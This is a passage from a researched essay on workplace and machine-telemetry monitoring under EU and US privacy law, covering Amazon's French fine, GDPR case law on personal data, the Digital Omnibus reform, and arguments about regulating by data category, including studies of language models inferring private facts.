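| 1 second, while storing items | Too fast | Too fast |
| 7 minutes, in the middle of a task | Latency | No indicator |
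| 7 minutes, just after a scheduled break | Latency | Latency |
| 13 minutes, in the middle of a task | Idle time | Idle time |

The regulator described a system in which a worker could hardly stop for a minute without being recorded, while the court described one in which a worker could stop for nine minutes in the middle of the morning, several times a day, without triggering anything. Much of the disagreement about whether the monitoring was excessive may therefore come from a disagreement about what it monitored.

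The court's version still describes only what Amazon chose to calculate, not everything its data could support. A seven-minute pause leaves no indicator, but anyone with the data can find its length by subtracting the time of the scan before it from the time of the scan after it. Storage time therefore matters, because a company that keeps a month of timed scans can later calculate an indicator it doesn't have today.

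The court agreed with the regulator on storage. According to ACA-Europe's summary, Amazon's fault was keeping the indicators for 31 days without distinction, for a variety of purposes. The GDPR requires an organisation to prove that it holds no more data than it needs, and PPC Land reports that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for the full 31 days. The court called this serious negligence. It set the fine at €15 million, which also covered the failings over temporary workers and cameras that Amazon had not contested. It declined to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, so other countries' courts are free to read the same articles of the GDPR more strictly.

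### Employers' and workers' arguments

Amazon defended the system as standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. It argued that a worker who stores items too fast has no time to inspect them or to reach and twist safely. It also said balancing the teams kept the work manageable for everyone. David Lewkowitz, president of Amazon France Logistique, made a similar case to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Space Daily, pointing to the tens of thousands of packages that pass through each centre every day.

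Other employers can also cite maintenance and training as reasons to link logs to workers. A log that shows which forklift hit a rack and who was driving helps an employer decide whether to repair the brakes or retrain the driver. After a serious accident, a record of who did what may be the only way to reconstruct events, and it can clear an operator as easily as implicate one.

The employees who complained to CNIL and the unions that have criticised Amazon's warehouses emphasise how constant measurement affects workers. PPC Land reports that French labour organisations argue productivity monitoring makes working conditions unhealthy. Part of their argument holds even if no manager ever misuses the data, because a worker who knows that a long pause will appear on a supervisor's screen may hurry back from the toilet or skip a conversation with a colleague who looks unwell. Participants in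 Sergeeva and colleagues' workshops were particularly worried about workers being assessed without their knowledge or consent. In some countries, works councils elected by staff have a say over monitoring devices for this reason.

Workers also complain about accuracy. Suppose one packing line jams twice a shift and another rarely jams. Someone on the first line might collect ten idle-time signals in a five-day week, while an equally diligent colleague on the second collects none. If a weekly assessment counts these signals, it measures how often the conveyor jams rather than how well the person works. The worker then has to prove that a belt was stuck three weeks ago, while the employer holds all the records.

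Much of the disagreement is about whether a given purpose requires naming the worker. To find a jam, Amazon needs only the place and the time. If twelve scanners on one line fall idle within the same minute, the line has failed, and a count of idle scanners in each area would show this without identifying who held them. Such counts would also protect workers from false signals, since no individual is at fault when the whole line stops. Advice about posture does have to reach the person who is stooping, but it has to reach them that day, and a month-old record of fast scans adds little. Training falls somewhere in between, and the regulator's proposal of weekly figures for each worker seems a reasonable compromise.

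In its response to the fine, Amazon promised to abandon the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to thirty. This suggests that the warehouses could run without the first indicator and with a much less sensitive version of the second. It doesn't prove that either was dispensable, because a company may give up a useful tool to settle a dispute. Two years later the Council of State held that both indicators had been lawful in their original form.

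## The legal line between personal and non-personal data

The GDPR covered Amazon's indicators because workers logged in to their scanners, so Amazon could link every scan to a named employee. Many machines collect data without a personal login, and the GDPR covers that data only if it meets the regulation's definition of personal data. A company that holds personal data needs a legal ground for using it, may keep it only as long as its purpose requires, and must usually show people their own records on request. If the data counts as non-personal, the company has none of these duties.

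### The two conditions

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Machine data can fall outside this definition because it doesn't relate to a person, as with a temperature reading from an unstaffed pump, or because the people it relates to can't be identified, as is perhaps the case with a summary of how forty unnamed drivers brake.

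The EU's Court of Justice explained the first condition in *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted a copy of his marked exam script. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A scanner log relates to a worker by its content because it records what they did. The temperature of a press describes the press, but it relates to the operator by its purpose if a manager collects it to check how carefully the operator works. If the manager collects it for maintenance but later uses it to cut the operator's bonus, it relates to the operator by its effect. The same data can therefore start to relate to a person when someone uses it in a new way.

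A person can be identifiable without being named. PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Concepts*, a guide for researchers, describes people as identified when someone can distinguish them from everyone else in a group. The GDPR's preamble adds that a holder must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including singling them out, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by another person. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time and the technology available, so whether data is personal can change while the data stays the same. For example, weekly codes on load profiles protected households fairly well against the matching methods of 2012 but much less well against the neural network of 2024.

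### Whose means count

The preamble's phrase "or by another person" has caused most of the disagreement. Suppose a grid operator gives a university a file of load profiles with codes in place of names, and keeps the list that links the codes to customers. On a broad reading, the file is personal data for everyone who holds it, because somebody can identify the customers. On a narrower, holder-relative reading, it is personal data for the university only if the university could identify the customers itself or with help it could realistically get. The file is personal data for the grid operator on both readings, because the operator has the list, so the readings differ only for other holders.

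In *Breyer* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the German politician Patrick Breyer sued the federal government for storing the internet addresses of people who visited its websites. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only the internet providers knew which customer had used each one. The Court held that data can be personal even if no single organisation holds everything needed to identify someone. The addresses were therefore personal data in the government's hands if German law allowed it, after a cyberattack, to go to the authorities, who could obtain the customer's name from the provider. The Court added that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

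In *Scania* (2023), the Court applied this reasoning to vehicles. A German association of parts dealers wanted the lorry manufacturer Scania to include vehicle identification numbers in the repair information that EU rules require manufacturers to share. The Court held that such a number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person, such as a dealer with the registration certificate, which shows the number and the registered keeper's name. If the dealers can make that link, the number is also personal data "indirectly" for the manufacturer that passes it to them, even if the manufacturer can't identify anyone. A number assigned to a company's vehicle doesn't identify a natural person in this way. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the dealers could actually make the link.

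The facts of *EDPS v SRB* (2025) are closest to the grid operator and the university. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, took over Spain's Banco Popular in 2017 and invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on their treatment. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could link the codes to people. Several shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, and the dispute went to court.

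The Court accepted that opinions relate to the people who express them. It rejected the idea that pseudonymised data is personal "in all cases and for every person", so a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone may hold non-personal data. But the duty to inform people arises when their data is collected, and the controller collecting it already knows who they are. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that this duty doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify them. The grid operator would have to tell its customers that the university will receive their data, even if the file were non-personal once the university had it.

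The ruling weakened the broad reading but did not make it easy for recipients of coded data to avoid data protection law. A university has a means of identifying customers if it employs a researcher with access to their bills, but may not if it holds only the coded file. Before the ruling, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had published draft guidelines that treated coded data as personal whenever the controller or anyone else could reasonably link it back. Doctrine, a legal-information company, argued in its consultation reply that this contradicted the Court's earlier decisions. The EDPB was still revising the guidelines in February 2026.

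### Mixed data and the Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, defines its scope by the machine that produces the data rather than the person the data describes. It covers connected products, such as cars, tractors, lifts and factory machines, that collect data about their use or surroundings and can send it elsewhere. The user, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases the product, can demand the data from whoever holds it, usually the manufacturer. The holder must provide it free of charge and, where feasible, continuously and in real time. The user can also have it sent to a third party, such as an independent repairer. Manufacturers must design products they put on the market from 12 September 2026 to make their data accessible.

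These rights cover raw and lightly processed data, and the Act's preamble excludes insights that the holder has derived with its own complex algorithms. A haulier can therefore obtain a lorry's braking record from the manufacturer but not necessarily the manufacturer's score for the driver. The haulier could, however, calculate its own score from the braking record.

Under the EU Data Act, the user of a machine is often not the person whose behaviour it records. When a warehouse company leases a forklift, for example, the user is the company rather than the employee who drives it. If the company asks the manufacturer for the driver's personal data, the manufacturer may hand it over only if there is a legal ground under the GDPR. The GDPR prevails where the two laws conflict.

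The same classification affects what the manufacturer may do with the data. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and may not use it to infer the user's finances, assets or production methods in ways that could harm the user's commercial position. The warehouse company therefore has some protection against inference from data about its machines, even when nobody could identify a person from it.

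Datasets often mix personal and non-personal data. One row of an excavator's log might contain the oil temperature, engine speed, position and driver's card number. If the manufacturer can separate the card number and position from the rest, the GDPR covers only the part that is still personal. But engine speed may show when the driver took a break, so the remaining data may still be personal after the card number is deleted. The EU's 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data leaves the GDPR in force where the two kinds are "inextricably linked". In its 2019 guidance on that regulation, the European Commission concludes that the GDPR then covers the whole dataset, even if the personal part is small. The Commission treats data as inextricably linked if separating it would be impossible, technically unfeasible or, in the controller's view, uneconomic.

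A manufacturer that can't tell whether its data is personal may breach the Data Act by refusing a request for data that turns out to be non-personal, or breach the GDPR by sharing, without a legal ground, data that turns out to be personal.

### Five machines

A sensor on a wind turbine's gearbox records vibration so that engineers can spot a worn bearing. The data describes the machine and the wind, so for most holders it does not relate to a person, but it can come to do so. When a technician stops the turbine for a repair, the vibration record shows how long the work took, and the operator's work order names the technician. If a farmer owns the turbine, someone could estimate the farmer's income from how fast it turns, and the land register may contain the farmer's name. Few people would go to that trouble, and a maintenance firm that sees only a turbine number can probably treat the data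 as non-personal.

When a lorry has one regular driver, data on harsh braking and long stops relates to that driver, and the haulier knows who that is. EU rules also require most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, which records driving time against the driver's personal card. The data is therefore plainly personal for the haulier. The manufacturer may see only a vehicle number, and since a company owns the lorry, the registration certificate doesn't name the driver. But if the manufacturer also runs the haulier's fleet software, it may already have the driver's name. Location data makes identification easier still, because a lorry parked outside the same house every weekend can be linked to that address.

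Suppose several drivers share a forklift. If they log in, the employer holds the list that matches driver codes to names. A leasing company that receives the same data might see only "driver 12", but it can follow driver 12 from shift to shift. A lease clause that forbids the company to ask for names supports its argument that the data is not personal in its hands, though a contractual promise is weaker than the kind of legal prohibition described in *Breyer*. Without logins, the employer can link the data to drivers through its roster, and perhaps through door badges or camera footage. If four people shared the truck and no record shows who drove it when, nobody may be able to attribute a particular stop to one of them. The data can still affect all four, and how the definition of personal data applies to information about "one of these four people" is not fully settled.

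In a one-person flat, nearly all the electricity use recorded by the meter relates to the resident, and the supplier and the grid operator can usually look up the resident's name. If the landlord pays the bill, the account is in the landlord's name, but the landlord knows who the tenant is. A researcher with a coded file of readings could identify the tenant only with the operator's list matching codes to customers or with some of the tenant's own readings, since a few consecutive readings are enough to single out most households. Whether the researcher holds personal data therefore depends on how realistically the researcher could obtain the list or the readings.

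A meter at a small substation serving fifty homes measures their combined power use, perhaps 36 kW on an ordinary evening. To work out one home's use, someone would need the readings of the other forty-nine, which usually only the grid operator or the suppliers hold, so the total is non-personal data for almost everyone else.

That can change if the publisher corrects it. Suppose the operator adds up fifty individual profiles and publishes a total of 36,250 W for 7 p.m. One resident then withdraws consent, and the operator republishes the total without that home as 35,310 W. Anyone who kept the first total can subtract the second and learn that the home was using 940 W. If they also know who withdrew, the withdrawal has revealed that resident's reading.

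In all five cases, the same data can be personal when one organisation holds it and non-personal when another does. To know whether it must comply with the GDPR, a company therefore has to consider its other records, its contracts and the people it could ask, as well as the file.

### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed writing the holder-relative test into Article 4(1), as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would have clarified that information can be personal for one organisation and not for another. An organisation would not hold personal data if it could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A separate Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria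 for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

Supporters argue that the change would align the text with the Court's decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, wants the test to depend on what the actual holder of the data can realistically do, and objects to regulators defining the limits of their own powers. The law firm Noerr argues in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that innovation suffers when companies are liable for abstract re-identification risks even though they have no practical way to re-identify anyone.

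If a company predicts bearing failures from coded factory logs and has no roster to identify the operators, nor any prospect of getting one, treating it like their employer does little for their privacy. The burden on the company would be smaller than it sounds, because Article 11 of the GDPR already exempts controllers from most individual requests when they can't identify the people concerned, unless those people supply information that identifies them. The company would still need a legal ground and adequate security.

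The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. According to Kaufmann (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*, their main objection was that the Commission had narrowed the concept of personal data by taking one element of one judgment without its context. They wanted to deal with the practical questions through guidelines. They also thought a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (opinion quoted in IAPP, 2026). They opposed Article 41a because it would let the Commission decide how far data protection law reaches.

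The case against the proposal is strongest on its last sentence. For example, a lorry manufacturer may be unable to identify drivers but send telemetry to a leasing company that can. Under *Scania*, data can be personal "indirectly" for an organisation that passes it to someone with the means to identify people. Under the Commission's accompanying explanation, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the data would have been personal only for the recipient. The sender could then have treated the transfer as outside the GDPR, which would have reduced protection. The case against the rest of the wording is weaker, because the court in *EDPS v SRB* already assessed identification from the recipient's position.

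Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned in comments quoted by IAPP that the reform could make it easier for organisations in complex chains to argue that data was "not personal" from their perspective. A car's data might pass from a device supplier to a cloud company, then to a scoring firm and an insurer, and only the insurer might admit to knowing the customer. The National Law Review article broadly supports the reform but raises a concern about persistent codes. A scheduling program could give worker 17 fewer shifts without anyone at the software company learning the worker's name. The article suggests that the definition of personal data should cover people who can be singled out and affected in this way.

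### From the Council to Parliament

National governments, negotiating in the Council, dropped the new definition and Article 41a from a draft dated 20 February 2026. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April a majority of governments wanted to keep both out, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators. In place of the Commission's wording, the note proposed an Article 29a, which would move part of the existing test for identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Barczentewicz reports that the May draft gave the EDPB twelve months to do this. The draft's preamble still required organisations to consider their "actual technical,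 organisational and legal capabilities", so it kept part of the holder-relative idea.

After further delays, the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, in Germany's case partly because there had been no prior impact assessment (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

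Parliament had not settled its position by early December 2026. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. Marina Kaljurand, who leads on it for the civil liberties committee, said in July that the reform should leave the definition of personal data alone (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Others disagree. The privacy campaign group noyb sorted more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament, and its *Ranking* (2026) reports that amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, include limits on the scope of privacy protection. The ranking reflects noyb's view of what is good for privacy, but the amendments show that a narrower definition could still return.

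Campaigners were still pressing Parliament in November, when a coalition appealed to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, the French human-rights league, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports a forecast from a European Trade Union Institute study that the Commission's package will weaken employees' data rights. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate the final text with the Council.

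Even if Parliament also rejects the Commission's wording, the broad reading won't return, because regulators and national courts must still follow the Court's judgments when they apply the existing definition. A company that holds coded logs and has no way to identify anyone can already rely on *EDPS v SRB*. The practical dispute is over whether senders remain responsible when recipients can identify people, and whether the Commission or the regulators write the detailed criteria. Barczentewicz thinks losing Article 41a matters more in practice than losing the new definition.

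### De-identification in the United States

US privacy law consists of federal laws for particular sectors and general privacy statutes in some twenty states. Under many of these laws, data legally counts as de-identified once a company meets set conditions. Under the federal health privacy rules, a hospital can de-identify a record by removing eighteen kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The list includes names, vehicle and device serial numbers, and dates more exact than a year. The last item covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and it is unclear whether a distinctive pattern of machine readings would count. Instead of removing everything on the list, the hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

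California's general privacy law is broader in one respect. It covers information that a company could reasonably link to a particular person or household, so a family's metered load profile can count as personal information even though it reflects several people. To treat data as de-identified, a company must take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification, promise publicly not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. In the forklift example, the leasing company's promise would be a condition of de-identified status in California, whereas in the EU it would be one piece of evidence about what the company is likely to do.

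State laws also give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health, race and precise location. This covers a car's coordinates but generally not its speed and steering signals, although someone may be able to reconstruct the route from them. California's utility regulator lets the large private utilities publish residential consumption by ZIP code only if each total covers at least 100 homes.

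US law can still apply to de-identified data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. It covers precise location data from more than 1,000 US devices even if the seller has de-identified it.

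## The argument against regulating by data category

The GDPR's limit to personal data is a category rule, and so are the lists of sensitive data in many American privacy laws. Several legal scholars think that rules of this kind, which depend on the type of data, aim at the wrong thing. Applied to machine telemetry, the case against them has five steps:

1. A category rule judges data by its kind, at the time someone collects it.
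2. What the data reveals depends also on the model, the auxiliary data and the holder.
3. Models derive personal facts from data outside the protected categories, accurately enough for people to act on them.
4. General-purpose models make this cheap for people without expertise.
5. Category rules therefore leave out harmful uses and burden harmless ones.

The American privacy scholar Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that the law should respond to harm and risk rather than to the type of data. Solove calls extra protection for sensitive data "a dead end" because the categories are arbitrary, their borders blur, and anyone can use ordinary data as a proxy for the sensitive kind. Solove thinks privacy law makes the same mistake more widely, since the data alone gives no useful basis for regulation.

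### Premise 1: category rules judge data by its kind

The lists of sensitive data in American state laws generally leave out a car's speed and steering signals, whatever the holder plans to do with them.

The GDPR is a less clear example of regulation by data category, because its tests of purpose, effect and means of identification already cover some of what critics want the law to consider.

In practice, though, an organisation has to classify a dataset before deciding what to do with it, and may never revisit the classification. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, notes that anonymous data can become personal while "just sitting there", as technology improves. So the premise holds for lists of data types and for the way many organisations are likely to apply the GDPR, but not for the text of the GDPR.

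### Premise 2: the model, the auxiliary data and the holder matter too

Electricity records have become much more detailed while remaining in one category, "energy usage data". Kugler and Hurley note in *Protecting Energy Privacy Across the Public/Private Divide* that American utilities now collect more than two thousand times as much information about a household as they used to. That is consistent with a change from one reading a month to one every 15 minutes, or 2,880 in a 30-day month. Kugler and Hurley argue that weak legal protection for these records did little harm when they revealed little, but that the records now need stronger protection.

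It would be wrong to conclude that the kind of data doesn't matter, since it limits what any method can learn. Let B be some behaviour, F the fine readings and C a coarser series calculated from F. Information theory gives

$$I(B;C) \le I(B;F)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However good the model, it can't recover from a monthly total what the addition destroyed. Auxiliary data, A, is different:

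$$I(B;C,A) = I(B;C) + I(B;A \mid C)$$

The last term can be large even when A alone reveals nothing about B. For example, a shift roster contains no information about breaks and an unlabelled press log contains none about Ben, but someone who has both can try to infer whether Ben took a break at 10:42. A better model only gets closer to the limit set by the data, whereas auxiliary data raises that limit. A rule that keeps readings coarse can therefore still work as models improve, but it may fail when someone obtains a second dataset.

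The line between personal and non-personal data causes further problems. In *Towards a Holistic Regulatory Approach for the European Data Economy*, Graef, Gellert and Husovec (2018) criticised the European Commission for building its data policy around non-personal data. They argued that datasets are often mixed and that the boundary of personal data is too fluid to base a rule on. They also argued that firms may be tempted to exploit the gap between two regimes when outsiders can't inspect the datasets. Finally, they argued that data has economic value whatever its legal class, and that there is no evidence that non-personal data matters more for innovation.

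Graef and colleagues worried that companies would classify data strategically. A tractor manufacturer, for example, could call a log personal to avoid sharing it with an independent repairer, then call the same log non-personal when a data broker offers to buy it. They wanted rules that apply to data regardless of category, with data protection built in from the start. The Data Act, adopted five years later, went part of the way. Its access rights cover both personal and non-personal data, but data holders still have to determine which is which.

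### Premise 3: people act on the inferences

One objection is that many inferences from telemetry are weak. Classifiers have predicted income from load profiles only slightly better than chance, and most high scores for recognising drivers come from tests on a single day's driving. If the inferences are usually poor, the unprotected data looks fairly safe.

But how accurate an inference must be depends on what it costs to be wrong. Suppose an inference is right with probability p, acting on a right one gains the actor b, and acting on a wrong one costs the actor c. Acting pays if

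$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

A pool-cleaning firm that loses €1 on each wasted leaflet and gains €9 from each useful one needs to be right only 10% of the time. The Austrian pool classifier would easily meet that threshold, even in an area where few homes have pools. An employer who gains €5,000 by dismissing an idle worker and pays €20,000 for a wrongful dismissal needs to be right 80% of the time. If the worker cannot prove the mistake and the expected cost drops to €1,000, the employer needs to be right only about 17% of the time.

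The term c counts only what the actor loses from a false alarm. Innocent households in Sacramento bore most of the harm from false alarms, so the police could act on fairly poor evidence. Weak inferences can therefore do more harm than strong ones, because more of the people they affect have done nothing to prompt them.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) argue that data protection law does too little about "high-risk inferences" and that the legal status of inferences is itself in dispute. They define high-risk inferences as those that damage privacy or reputation, or that feed into important decisions but are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Under the right they propose, an organisation would have to justify such an inference in advance by explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision,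 and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The proposal would keep the law's categories of data and add a duty that applies when someone draws a conclusion.

The objection still has some force against the different approach of treating the source data as if it were the sensitive fact. Classifying every meter reading as financial data because it gives a faint clue to income would burden suppliers and researchers for little benefit.

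The premise also overstates how much of the evidence comes from outside the protected categories. Amazon's scans and General Motors' trip records were linked to named people, so they were personal data from the start. The better evidence is that software can link coded load profiles from week to week and reconstruct routes from speed and accelerator signals.

### Premise 4: general-purpose models make inference cheap

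*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of this premise, though not on industrial telemetry. In the study, 465 American adults were paid $15 to install a phone app, PRIVA-SEE. With permission, the app collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. Two off-the-shelf Llama models, one for text and one for images, then generated guesses about matters such as the user's health, politics and relationships. A further step selected the five guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, and the participant rated each one.

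Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% somewhat inaccurate, 17.8% extremely inaccurate and the remaining 3.6% in between. About one guess in twelve concerned a medical condition. The model inferred one participant's religion from organisation names in their contacts that included a term common in the Mormon church. The process took under three minutes per person on average, and nobody had to collect labelled examples or train a model.

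These accuracy figures rest only on participants' own ratings, with no comparison against generic guesses. An inference such as "You are a homeowner with a moderate to high income" is true of many people. Some results were hardly inferences, such as when the model read an insurance policy number from a user's data. Radway and colleagues also spent considerable time tuning the prompts, so the method took some skill, though not a statistician's. But the models date from 2024 and the researchers limited the data and computing time, so a company with a current model could probably do better.

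In 11.9% of the inaccurate cases, the guess was true of someone else. One participant, for example, said the husband was the one with the fairly high income. This mistake seems even more likely with an electricity meter that a family shares than with a phone, which usually has one main user.

A language model can interpret a phone calendar entry containing the word "ultrasound" because its training text includes many uses of that word, whereas a 2,000 W jump in telemetry has no such meaning until someone relates it to kettles.

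Tests of language models on meter readings support this. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of appliances, some context and a few example readings, then asked them to identify appliances from the total reading without further training. The models showed only basic ability and did worse than trained networks in complex cases, but unlike those networks, they explained their answers in plain language.

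A year later, a specialised model with a plain-language interface did much better. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ask for Any Appliance*, trained one network on 645,000 sequences of power readings from seven public collections. A user supplies the total readings and a short description of an appliance, for example that a microwave draws high power in brief bursts, and the network estimates when that appliance ran and how much power it drew. On homes and periods outside its training data, it scored an event F1 of 0.556, close to the scores of the best networks built for a single appliance. The model is 15 MB and runs in about 5.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

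The interface has limits. When microwaves were left out of training, the network was poor at finding them, and ten recorded examples raised its ranking score only from 0.132 to 0.214 out of 1. Ten examples did not help it find dishwashers, whose cycle is too long for a short recording to capture. The training data also came at intervals of 1 to 60 seconds, so the results don't apply to half-hourly load profiles. Still, the model reduces the expertise needed for this kind of inference. Wang and colleagues did the difficult work once, and someone who knows nothing about load monitoring could reuse it by typing a sentence.

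General-purpose models are much further behind for cars. *DriveDNA* tested whether a method could tell if two stretches of driving came from the same person, using drivers who were not in the networks' training data. The table gives the probability that a method scores a true match above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary comparison | Same car model and similar conditions |
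|---|---|---|
| Small language model, readings converted to text | 0.596 | 0.551 |
| General time-series model | 0.636 | 0.596 |
| Hand-picked statistics | 0.707 | 0.550 |
| Best network trained for the task | 0.935 | 0.811 |

The untuned models barely beat guessing once the driving conditions matched, which suggests they had mostly picked up the road and the traffic. The table is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because this language model has only about four billion parameters and the test used its internal summary of the readings rather than asking it a question. In a separate task, predicting hard braking or sharp steering a few seconds ahead, the best untuned model scored 0.759 against 0.857 for a trained one, and newer models did not reliably beat older ones.

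Language models can also reduce the work of building a specialist model. In *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025), a language model wrote descriptions of driving behaviour from in-vehicle sensor data, which the paper rates as comparable to an expert's. The researchers used these descriptions to train a separate classifier that needs only CAN bus signals. This removes much of the hand-labelling, but it doesn't produce the labels of who was driving that attribution requires.

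A coding agent could go further by downloading public data and code and training a specialist model for a user who couldn't do it alone. *DriveDNA*'s code is public, so this would be easy to test, but none of these studies tested it. Such an agent seems the most likely way for the premise to become true of telemetry, since it would let a novice use the method that scored 0.935 instead of the one that scored 0.596.

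Industry is also building tools for asking questions about meter data in plain language. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) describes OpenMeter, which runs openly available models on the organisation's own computers so that no readings go to a cloud provider. This does not limit what a manager with access to the system can ask about the night shift. The same paper cites a review which found that most proposed uses of language models in energy were still concepts, so such tools may not be common yet.

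The premise is well supported for calendars and contact lists. For telemetry, it is partly true of fine-grained meter readings and unproven for vehicles, and the sources contain no comparable test on factory or warehouse logs.

### Treatment by group prediction

Most of the harms described so far depend on linking data to a particular person, as when an insurer raises a named customer's premium or a manager questions the operator on the roster. Other decisions don't need that link, because the decision-maker learns a pattern from some people and applies it to anyone who resembles them.

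Suppose a manufacturer finds, in the logs of a thousand forklifts, that drivers who brake late and turn sharply have more accidents. It programs its new trucks to reduce their top speed for the rest of the shift if the first ten minutes show that pattern. The trucks have no login, delete the readings each evening and send nothing to anyone, so nobody could identify a driver from the data. Yet a driver on piece rates who was carrying an awkward load that morning earns less that day because of a pattern found in other people's driving.

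It is uncertain whether the GDPR would cover the forklift's readings. Purtova discusses a similar case, advertising screens that estimate a viewer's age, sex and mood and choose an advert to match, but cannot recognise the viewer again. In 2017 the Irish regulator considered that this technology did not process personally identifiable data. Purtova thinks that choosing an advert for someone singles that person out, which would make the data personal. On that view, the forklift's readings would probably be personal data too.

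Techniques that hide individual contributions, such as differential privacy, don't help much here because the other drivers' logs are enough to produce the forklift's rule. Consent fails for the same reason, since a driver who refuses to share data gains nothing. Bits & Bäume's *What Your Data Discloses About Others* (2023) argues that a right to consent loses its force when the risk falls on people other than the one who shares the data.

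Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) gives the most developed account of this. Viljoen argues that companies collect data largely to relate people to one another as members of populations, and that laws built on individual control or payment do not address this. Pałka's *Harmed While Anonymous* also looks beyond the split between personal and non-personal data. Both accounts explain why a rule based on whether data identifies someone leaves out forklift telemetry.

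That gap is not always a fault. Insurers charged young drivers more long before anyone collected telemetry, and a truck that slows itself when it detects erratic driving may prevent an injury. Group prediction can be unfair when the pattern is a proxy for something like disability, when the prediction is inaccurate, or when the person affected can't find out about it. A rule based only on whether anyone is identifiable would not separate these cases from harmless ones, and neither would a ban on all prediction from telemetry.

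### Premise 5: from imperfect rules to bad ones

Even if the earlier premises were all true, they would show only that categories sort some uses wrongly, as any simple rule does. A speed limit, for example, forbids some safe driving on an empty road and allows some dangerous driving in fog. To show that category rules are bad policy, a critic has to compare them with the alternatives on three points: the harm from the uses they allow, the burden on the harmless uses they restrict, and the effort of deciding and checking cases. Critics have concentrated on the first two and defenders on the third.

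Defenders of regulating by data category have a good point that such rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can open a file and see whether it contains coordinates. To find out whether a company used braking data to guess which drivers were ill, the inspector needs the company's models and internal messages, and might still fail. A court would then have to decide how much harm the guess did.

Only some data categories are easy to apply, such as "coordinates" or "readings more frequent than daily". "Personal data" is harder, because whether data is personal depends on who holds it, and judges can take years to settle a single dispute about it. Solove adds that many laws also protect data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. Taken literally, that rule makes nearly all personal data sensitive and puts most organisations in breach. A category is no longer simple to apply if defining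 it requires an analysis of possible inferences.

Rules about data categories can also act earlier than rules about harm, because they can stop the collection, whereas a rule about harm usually takes effect only once a use is planned or somebody has been harmed. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes this case in COHUBICOL's *The Fundamental Issues with the Harms-Based Approach* (2023), a reply to Purtova. Hildebrandt regards the GDPR as a first line of defence against the appetite for data, and thinks that its limits on how much organisations may collect, and for what purposes, can prevent some of the damage. This argument is hard to answer, because future models cannot analyse readings that were never kept.

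### The rule that worked in Sacramento

The Sacramento case is awkward for critics of category rules. The residents won under a statute that protects a named category, the customer data of publicly owned electricity companies. The judge didn't have to decide how much a load profile reveals, whether the cannabis filter was accurate or how badly the letters had harmed anyone. Under a harm-based rule, the residents might have had to prove all three.

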